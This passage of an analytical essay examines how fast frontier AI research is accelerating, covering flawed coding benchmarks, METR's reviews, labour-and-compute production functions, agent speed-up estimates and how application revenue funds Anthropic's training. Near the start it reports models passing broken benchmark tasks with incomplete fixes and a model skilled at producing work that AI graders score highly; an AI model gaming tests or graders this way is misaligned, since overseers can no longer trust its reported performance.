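OpenAI also soon stopped recommending the successor. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the benchmark's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. To reach 80.3%, the top model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities, so the broken tasks may have led researchers to work on the wrong problems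 as well as making scores misleading.

The best measurement of the gap between tests and real work is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the approval rates for the AI-written changes by 68% to correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

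Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. Reasons for rejection included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the original problem.

The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually respond to comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented some of the rejections. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The study covers only three projects. It also includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

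It's also uncertain whether the gap was growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was only weakly significant. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best at their release. The models also improved in ways that the tests don't reward, such as code quality, which was the main advance from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

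More recent complaints are about a different kind of gap. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and found them mostly negative, even though the model matches or beats its rivals on many benchmarks. Mowshowitz thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and is very good at producing work that an AI grader will score highly. User reactions are weaker evidence than METR's blind reviews, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also conceded that the company had "more work ahead" to make its models pleasant to work with.

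## What does extra engineering labour add inside a frontier lab?

Shares of past progress don't tell a lab how much faster its models would improve if it hired another hundred engineers. To estimate that, researchers use a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. A widely used one comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

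pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Research compute is the computing power a lab spends on experiments and development. Both inputs start at 1, which stands for their present amounts, so the present pace is also 1. Doubling labour alone gives 2^0.55, or 1.46 times the pace, and doubling both inputs gives exactly 2. Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement and considers two other pairs somewhat plausible:

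| Change | Exponents 0.55 and 0.45 | Exponents 0.7 and 0.3 | Exponents 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.23 |
| Twice the research compute | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.62 |
| Twice as much of both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Labs also improve their models by making training runs bigger, which the formula leaves out. Greenblatt credits algorithms with about two thirds of AI progress and growing training runs with the other third. Doubling labour would then make overall AI progress 1.31 times as fast (2/3 × 1.46 + 1/3).

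Doubling labour in this formula means that everyone at the company thinks, writes and codes twice as fast. Doubling the headcount adds less, because new people have to coordinate with the old ones and some work has to happen in sequence. If doubling the number of engineers had the same effect as everyone working 1.5 times as fast (an invented figure), AI progress would be only 1.17 times as fast.

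The gain also wears off. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a faster lab uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it has to keep adding labour or compute to maintain its pace.

### When more labour can't replace chips

Greenblatt's formula is of a type called Cobb-Douglas, which assumes that labour can partly make up for a shortage of compute. For example, researchers with few chips can design their experiments more carefully and drop weak ideas earlier. But they still have to run some experiments. A more general formula has an extra number, σ, for how easily one input replaces the other:

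pace = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × research compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 1, this turns into the Cobb-Douglas formula. With σ below 1 the inputs are complements, so extra labour is worth little without extra compute. With σ above 1 they are substitutes. If research compute stays at its present level, the pace of software progress is:

| Labour | Complements (σ = 0.5) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
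|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 | 1.46 | 1.51 |
| 4 times | 1.70 | 2.14 | 2.40 |
| 10 times | 1.98 | 3.55 | 4.79 |
| Unlimited | 2.22 | unlimited | unlimited |

The value of σ hardly matters for an ordinary hiring decision, because 10% more labour speeds up software progress by about 5% in all three columns. It is crucial for forecasting what millions of AI researchers could do.

The best-known attempt to measure σ, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), got contradictory results from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If labour and compute were complements, labs should have spent a growing share of their research budgets on people. They didn't, so the paper's first model found that the two are substitutes. The second model counted compute in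 frontier-sized experiments, which became more expensive as AI models grew. Labs spent more on compute relative to labour as this happened, which is consistent with the two being complements.

Researchers tend to think compute is a tighter limit than labour. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about what would happen if labs suddenly had abundant cognitive labour. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. These are opinions about a hypothetical case, but they count against the most optimistic column of the table.

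### Where labs spend their compute

Labs use most of their compute for research and training, and final training runs seem to take only a small part of that. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and training and about $2 billion on compute for serving customers. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to final training runs for released models, and the rest went to experiments and models that were never released.

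Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing also suggests that final training runs account for a small share of spending on research and training. Downing's estimate leaves about $6 billion for that spending in the first half of 2026. Kaplan gives a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of that year's Claude models, which would take an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed about 70 million hours. At $2 an hour, a rough estimate of the cost is $140 million, or about 2% of the $6 billion. Ten such runs would cost less than a quarter of it.

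The check is rough because Anthropic's largest models may have taken more compute, and because the remainder also covers other uses, such as generating synthetic data. A similar calculation for OpenAI gives a similar answer. Epoch AI converts the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. A training run on 50,000 H100s would use 3% of that capacity.

Outsiders still know very little about how labs divide the rest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. But when METR examined Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety.

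A lab's spending also hints at the exponents, because under Cobb-Douglas a lab that spends its money well divides it between labour and compute in proportion to them. The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Labour's share is 41%, which suggests an exponent of about 0.4 instead of 0.55. With Epoch's broader compute figure of $5 billion, the exponent would fall to 0.12, and doubling labour would speed up software progress by only 9%. However, salaries leave out equity, which makes up much of a researcher's pay, so the true exponent is probably higher than either number. A lab also can't hire skilled researchers as freely as it can rent chips, so its spending may not match what each input is worth.

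### AI coding agents as extra labour

Since late 2025, AI coding agents have given labs a large amount of extra engineering labour without a matching increase in staff. This should show what more labour does, if someone can measure both the extra labour and the extra progress.

Surveys are the easiest way to measure the labour. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on Slack, and the median respondent said AI had multiplied their output by 4. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely if it meant that everyone was effectively working four times as fast, and guessed a factor of about 1.55. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic staff survey because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

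People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Agents have improved greatly since then, but people's estimates may be no more accurate. A respondent who says "four times faster" may be thinking of a task that nobody would have done without AI, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would have been good enough.

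To reduce this problem, METR asked 349 technical workers, mostly outside AI labs, about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who know the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also examined the claims of seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more. It could see the resulting work in two cases, and concluded that both people had overstated the gain.

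Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from code instead. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and coding and other work combine as in a Cobb-Douglas formula. Then their total output rose by:

8^0.5 = 2.83

Kwa found that total output is close to 2.8 times its old level whether coding substitutes well or poorly for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers will have moved much of their time from coding to other work, raising output there, and agents must have made coding more than 20 times as fast to explain the amount of code produced. If it substitutes well, researchers now spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold speed-up is enough.

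The quality of the code matters more. In METR's trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they used AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. People also use agents to write code that hardly matters. Kwa chose 2.5 as a reasonable central figure but says others at METR disagree.

Greenblatt's formula shows what each estimate would mean for the pace of AI progress if research compute didn't change:

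| Estimate of labour speed-up | Factor | Implied pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, value of work | 1.4 to 2 | 1.14 to 1.31 |
| Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic, with Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.18 |
| Kwa's estimate for Anthropic, from code output | 2.5 | 1.44 |
| Anthropic's Slack poll | 4 | 1.76 |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff, cited by Cotra in November 2026 | 12 | 2.95 |

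The estimates vary so widely that measuring labour alone gives little indication of how much agents have helped. Some of the variation is real, because the later estimates refer to stronger models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The alternative is to measure progress and work backwards to its causes. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

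METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

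If so, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. By Greenblatt's formula, with research compute unchanged, agents would have had to make Anthropic's staff about 3.8 times as fast to achieve this. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks the required staff speed-up may now be nearer 10 times, because Anthropic has already used up many of the easier ideas.

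Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors. METR took no payment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it, but doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

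The measured acceleration drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's older scores are too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

nostalgebraist's account of late 2025 offers another. If Anthropic was then getting the benefit of large-scale RL that OpenAI had already had, its own curve would steepen more than the curve for the whole field, even if agents had contributed nothing. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration but thinks AI explains most of what has kept it going. The duration alone can't settle this. According to Kourabi and Patel, post-training drove OpenAI's gains for about 18 months, so a similar run at Anthropic that began in October 2025 could last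 into 2027.

Some Anthropic employees also preferred other explanations. dprkay counted two researchers who mentioned hiring among the eleven quoted in METR's report. One called it the biggest factor and the other called it one of the two biggest. A third favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. dprkay suspects that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate.

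### Did the extra progress need extra compute?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress sped up but disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. If agents make researchers K times as productive, they also produce more ideas worth testing, so the lab has a strong incentive to increase its research compute K-fold as well. Greenblatt's formula then gives:

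pace = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Labour accounts for 55% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and compute for 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR credits to AI in the same way gives 44 percentage points to AI itself and 36 to research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but research compute is a separate quantity.

The weak point is that Tadepalli has no data on how much extra compute Anthropic bought and infers it from the company's incentives. Extra chips may also be expensive, since a lab has to buy them or divert them from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that AI would get back to 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

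Public figures on Anthropic's spending aren't enough to settle the question. Its compute bill has been growing about fourfold a year, but compute was already growing fast under the old pace of progress, so only faster growth could explain an acceleration. Anthropic has also moved compute from customers to research and training, whose share rose from about 60% in 2025 to roughly 70% in early 2026. In the formula, that shift contributes a factor of 1.17^0.45, a 7% increase. So the argument depends mainly on whether Anthropic's total compute began to grow faster in late 2025, or whether it moved chips from training runs to experiments. Quarterly figures for research compute would show whether either happened.

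METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought extra chips because agents had produced more ideas to test, METR can reasonably credit AI with both the ideas and the chips. But an estimate of what labour adds by itself should exclude the chips. If Anthropic did match the extra labour with extra compute, agents needed to make its staff only about 2.1 times as fast, not 3.8, to produce the progress that METR attributes to AI. Without the extra compute, that labour would have made AI progress 1.33 times as fast instead of 1.7.

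Agents also make labour and compute harder to separate, because they run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days, about the cost of another well-paid engineer, although OpenAI's actual cost is below list price. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats compute for agents and compute for experiments as separate inputs, and adds data and human labour as possible bottlenecks.

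### Which roles are still scarce

OpenAI also estimates in its report that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models.

An engineer who watches training runs for crashes and odd readings is therefore easier to replace than one who makes inference faster. Serving code has to work across thousands of chips, and a mistake can slow or interrupt a product that many people use. Inference also generates the rollouts for RL, so a shortage of people who can write this code may slow training too. However, the success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents. If they handed over the easy part of one job and the hard part of another, the difference in success rates reflects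 their choices more than the jobs. A low success rate also doesn't show that the work is valuable.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division, saying that in engineering, people still set the goal but no longer have to supply the method. The other half of building a model is deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its agents sped up work mostly by carrying out engineering tasks, not by exercising research judgement. By October, according to METR, AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

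In one of METR's interviews, quoted by Barlark, an Anthropic researcher said the team was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This fits the estimates above. If agents sped up progress by making code faster to write, then writing code must have been a bottleneck in 2025, and one more person who mainly turns clear instructions into code now adds less than before.

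The shortages most likely to hold back a frontier lab today are of researchers who can choose good experiments, engineers who can run more experiments on the same chips, and specialists in the large-scale systems that agents still handle badly. The evidence for this list is thin: two companies' descriptions of their own agents, a handful of interviews, and a report with most of its best evidence removed. None of it directly covers Google DeepMind. Parts of the list could also be out of date by the middle of 2027, given that the OpenAI success rate doubled in seven months.

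## Does application revenue speed up frontier training?

Customers now pay for much of the compute that Anthropic uses for research and training, so applications as a group probably speed up frontier training. A single application company adds very little, and even less if its customers would otherwise have bought a similar product. A lab can spend application revenue on chips or use its growing sales to raise more money from investors.

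### Following a dollar

Suppose a programmer pays a start-up $20 a month for a coding assistant, and the start-up spends, say, $10 of that on access to Claude. Anthropic first has to pay for the chips that process the programmer's requests. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of about $16.3 billion. That is about 15% of revenue, or $1.50 of the $10.

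Anthropic's total bill for compute and infrastructure in those six months was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Subtracting the cost of serving customers leaves about $6.5 billion, mostly for research and training. This is 40% of revenue, or $4 of the $10. The remaining $4.50 covers salaries, sales costs and everything else, including savings. So about 20 cents of each dollar that the programmer pays ends up buying compute for research and training. (Kahn gives a higher figure of $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, but that exceeds the company's entire compute bill, so it must include other costs.)

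A lab keeps less when it sells through a cloud provider. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that OpenAI receives about 20 cents of each dollar customers spend on its models through Microsoft's cloud, and counts only those 20 cents as revenue. Anthropic counts the full dollar and lists the cloud provider's share as a sales cost, so the two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable.

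The $4 for research doesn't stay with Anthropic either. The company gets most of its chips through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, customers and competitors (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Some of the programmer's money may therefore help Google train Gemini.

### How much comes from coding tools and large customers?

Usage fees brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the rest, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Companies that build products on Claude pay usage fees, but so do banks and manufacturers that use it internally, so the share from companies building products must be below 79%, perhaps well below.

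Coding tools probably account for much of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of the company's 2025 revenue, or about $550 million each. Some investors guessed that they were the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If so, the two supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue that year, in addition to whatever it earned from its own coding product, Claude Code.

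Anthropic now depends less on any single customer. Sacra reports that no customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest together provided about 25% over that period and 21% in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous year. An application company that spends $10 million a year is therefore one of Anthropic's larger customers, but it provides only about 0.03% of revenue.

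Application companies can also move their spending to other models. Cursor and GitHub Copilot both offer models from several labs, and Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic lost that revenue, but it still went to a frontier lab.

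### Customers replaced investors as the main source of money

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The company spent $433 million on compute that year, according to You. The table compares those figures with later ones from Sacra and Forlini.

| Period | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute spending per dollar of revenue |
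|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.60 |
| January to September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $1.72 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

In 2023, investors paid for almost all of Anthropic's compute. By mid-2026, revenue could cover all of it with money left over.

Serving customers has also become far more profitable. Kahn reports that the cost of serving them was 135% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while revenue grew 14-fold. That implies a cost of about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, on revenue of $1.2 billion. Only about 12% of revenue was left for everything else, compared with 85% a year later. If these figures are right, $10 million from an application company left Anthropic with $1.2 million after serving costs in early 2025 and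 $8.5 million a year later.

The trend partly reversed in the third quarter. Compute rose to 58% of revenue, as Dina (2026) highlights in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. Compute costs helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million, though Rijo explains that a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations was another large cause.

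OpenAI still relies more on investors. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that its annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. But Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is more than its revenue would cover even if all of it went to compute. According to the news site Your AI Reference (2026), OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, enough to cover the shortfall many times over.

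### Revenue as evidence for investors

A lab's sales can help it raise more money from investors than the sales themselves bring in. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion by early June 2026. Over roughly the same period, its valuation rose from $61.5 billion to $965 billion, according to Sacra. In its last private funding round before its stock market listing, Anthropic raised $65 billion, or about $1.40 for every dollar of annualised revenue.

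Some of the investment in frontier training would have come without application sales, because better models attract investors as well as customers. The sales also depend on new models. Models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue (Azhar 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*). Application companies help turn better models into revenue, but without new models there would be much less revenue to spend on chips.

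More capital also might not buy more chips right away. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Hutcheson argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that a shortage of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic's commitments for the year from October 2026 come to $69.8 billion, about half of its cash and short-term investments, so an extra $10 million would probably go unspent for a while.

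Revenue matters more for chips that a lab orders years in advance, because a lab that expects strong sales can order more of them. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, and much of that falls due after 2030. The company says in its filing that to pay for them it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly".

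Some evidence suggests that application revenue has already sped up frontier training. In December 2025, Anthropic told investors that it planned to spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029. By September 2026, its known agreements could cost up to $517 billion over about ten years, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of spending, so the increase is smaller than it looks. But 龙 attributes the rush to buy computing power directly to surging demand for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work. Both are applications, though Anthropic makes them itself.

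### The ChatGPT case

The best-known example of an application attracting investment is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Less than two months later, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and Google soon introduced a competing chatbot. But Microsoft had already invested in 2019 and 2021, so it might well have invested again without ChatGPT.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Critics had argued that it was harmful overall, partly because it made AI more commercially useful and so sped up the race to build stronger systems. Christiano thought RLHF had little effect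 on revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

A commenter on the post found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. They guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of research investment would have, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. They attributed most of the success to RLHF, since it was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

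Another comment on the post argued that RLHF would probably have been used even without the early safety research. According to the comment, ChatGPT came from a team led by John Schulman, who already focused on reinforcement learning and would have built "this or something else equally good". If so, the early work on RLHF brought the investment forward only slightly, even if ChatGPT attracted the full $10 billion.

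The $10 billion is a guess, but a sum that size would have been about 23 times what Anthropic spent on compute in 2023. The claim that RLHF was the only difference is weaker. ChatGPT used a newer base model than GPT-3, and anyone could use it for free through a simple chat page. OpenAI had also been selling access to models trained with RLHF since early 2022 without causing nearly as much excitement. This suggests the product itself mattered a great deal, which supports the view that application work can move the frontier.

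But few applications can have that effect. Most investors learned from ChatGPT about demand they hadn't known existed. They learn almost nothing new from another customer-service bot in 2026, although its spending still adds a little to the revenue figures they look at.

### What a $10 million customer adds

Consider an application company that spends $10 million a year on access to Claude. A rough estimate of its direct effect is:

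effect = spending × margin × share reinvested / lab's yearly compute budget

The margin is the 85% of revenue left after serving customers. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion of the $13.9 billion left in the first half of 2026 on compute for research and training, so the share reinvested is 47%. Its compute budget is about $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. This gives:

$10 million × 0.85 × 0.47 / $40 billion = $4 million / $40 billion = 0.01%

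Anthropic's compute spending roughly quadruples every year, so it grows by 0.01% in 38 minutes, and the customer lets Anthropic reach any given level of spending that much sooner. The frontier moves forward by less than 38 minutes, because research also needs things other than compute.

The result changes if revenue also attracts investment. If each dollar of revenue brings in $1.40 of capital, as in Anthropic's last private round, and the company reinvests the same 47% of it, the customer adds another $6.6 million. This estimate is generous because investors provide the capital once, while the customer pays every year.

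The result also changes if the application company's customers would otherwise have bought a rival product. Suppose that without the company, 90% of its spending on Claude would have reached Anthropic through a competitor. Then only a tenth of the effect is due to the company.

| Assumption | Extra money for research and training compute | Share of Anthropic's compute budget | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
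| All of the revenue is new to Anthropic | $4.0 million | 0.010% | 38 minutes |
| The revenue also attracts capital | $10.6 million | 0.026% | 100 minutes |
| Rivals using Claude would have replaced 90% of it | $0.4 million | 0.001% | 4 minutes |
| It attracts capital, but rivals would have replaced 90% | $1.1 million | 0.003% | 10 minutes |

If the rival products would have used OpenAI's models instead of Claude, Anthropic gains the full amount but OpenAI loses revenue, so the combined effect on the two labs could be close to zero.

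The weakest number in the estimate is the share reinvested. The 47% is an average, but the estimate depends on how Anthropic would use one more dollar. With $131 billion in the bank, it might not spend that dollar on chips at all. Or the extra revenue might lead it to sign a larger long-term contract, which would make the true share higher.

### Serving customers also uses chips and staff

The estimate assumes that Anthropic can buy as many chips as it can afford. If it can't, serving the customer may slow research down. This customer's requests use about $1.5 million of compute a year. If those chips would otherwise have run experiments, and Anthropic can't replace them, it loses 0.004% of its research and training compute, which is a delay of about 14 minutes by the same method.

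Chips have been scarce in 2026. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion this year and still weren't buying enough compute to meet demand. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting compute rose 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% annually. When every lab has more revenue but chip makers can't produce much more, some of the money only pushes up prices. Higher prices encourage companies to build more data centres, but that takes years.

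Anthropic's record suggests that serving customers has not crowded out research so far. The share of its compute used for research and training rose in early 2026, while revenue was growing faster than ever. The $5 billion of short-term compute shows that the company could get more chips quickly if it paid extra, though each dollar spent this way buys less research than one spent under a long-term contract.

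Product work also takes staff. Anthropic needed engineers for each of the tools it added in 2026 for documents, slides, design and legal work, though many of those engineers probably couldn't have moved straight into model training. Research loses more when product work takes people who run models efficiently across thousands of chips, because research needs the same skills. Outside application companies hire their own engineers, so they may save the lab some product work.

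### Google can train without this revenue

Google earns most of its money from advertising and can use those profits to train models. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had computing power equivalent to 1–2.5 million H100 chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, and Anthropic almost certainly had far fewer than OpenAI. So Google DeepMind had roughly as much compute as OpenAI without having to sell access to models to pay for it.

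A customer who spends $10 million on Gemini therefore probably adds less to frontier training than one who spends $10 million on Claude. The spending could still influence how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products, but Epoch AI is very uncertain about that division. Strong demand for cloud services might even leave DeepMind with fewer chips.

Google also gains when application companies choose Claude. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute under long-term agreements. Google's share has since risen to about $121 billion. Some of this covers Google's costs, but Google could spend the profit on Gemini.

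Google also limits how much application revenue can affect the frontier as a whole, because it could still have trained frontier models if Anthropic and OpenAI had earned much less, though it might have been under less pressure to hurry.

### Is application work negligible, or does it feed the race?

People who think application work is negligible can cite the 38 minutes and a comparison with research work. If a lab with 1,000 equally productive researchers hired one more, its software progress would speed up by at most 0.055% under Greenblatt's formula. The $4 million from the application company would raise research compute by about 0.014%, which would speed up software progress by about 0.006%. The extra researcher's effect would be up to about nine times that of the application company's revenue. The number of researchers is invented, but the gap would still be large at a lab with several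 thousand.

People who think application work speeds up the AI race can reply that this is the wrong comparison, because thousands of companies are making the same choice. Without any revenue, Anthropic's $131 billion would cover only about 15 months of compute, before salaries, if its spending kept quadrupling every year, and investors would be unlikely to replace the missing revenue for long. By this reasoning, each company is responsible for a small part of a large effect, as each factory is for a small part of a city's pollution. Each company's contribution is also large relative to its spending, since every dollar spent on model access funds about 40 cents of research and training compute.

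The two positions answer different questions. Application revenue as a whole now matters a great deal to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the frontier would probably advance more slowly without it. But someone deciding whether to start or join a typical application company should use the smaller estimate, because most of its customers would otherwise buy something similar.

The exceptions are products that create a new kind of demand or become a large part of a lab's sales. The two customers that each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 may have been exceptions. At the margins of early 2025, $550 million in revenue would have left only about $66 million after serving costs. But Anthropic was raising billions that year from investors who were watching its revenue grow, and losing either customer could have led them to offer less.

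## Do techniques, usage data and people flow from applications to frontier labs?

Frontier labs learn from people who use their models, but application companies are rarely the clear source. Players of a game discovered the best-known technique that came from users, and Google researchers later discovered it independently. Usage data mostly helps the company that owns the product. Hiring from application companies is easier to observe, but the most prominent researcher to join a frontier lab this way had already spent most of his career at that lab.

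For each case, it helps to ask whether the contribution reached a frontier model, how long that took, and whether the lab would soon have had it anyway.

### Two theories of how users help

Economists call a technology, such as electricity or the computer chip, general-purpose if many industries can use it and it keeps improving. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) argue that progress in such a technology encourages progress in its applications, and vice versa. Better chips make new devices possible, and the new devices raise the return on improving chips.

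Suppose a lab could make its model 10% more useful for $60 million and would capture a fifth of the extra value. If the applications built on the model are worth $2 billion, the improvement creates $200 million of value and the lab gets $40 million, so the work doesn't pay. If application companies find new uses that raise the total to $5 billion, the lab gets $100 million and the work pays, even though nobody outside has taught the lab anything. The theory therefore predicts that applications speed up the frontier mainly through demand, which shows up in a lab's revenue.

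In *Democratizing Innovation*, the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel (2005) describes inventors he calls lead users, who have a need before most of the market does and would gain a lot from a solution, so they build one themselves. They often give it away, because they benefit from using it rather than selling it. In a later article with the same title, von Hippel (2009) says such inventions compete with manufacturers' own work but also provide material for it.

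Users also know things that manufacturers can't easily find out. Von Hippel (1995), in *User Learning, "Sticky Information," and User-Based Design*, calls information sticky if it is very costly or impossible to transfer. For example, a lawyer may see at once that a contract summary is useless but struggle to write a rule that would have prevented it. Users' needs also change as they learn what a product can do.

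On this theory, users should discover new ways of working with models before the labs do. Labs that want to know what users need should build their own products, record how people use them, or hire people who already know. The theory gives less reason to expect application companies to improve pretraining, since few of them pretrain models.

### Step-by-step prompting

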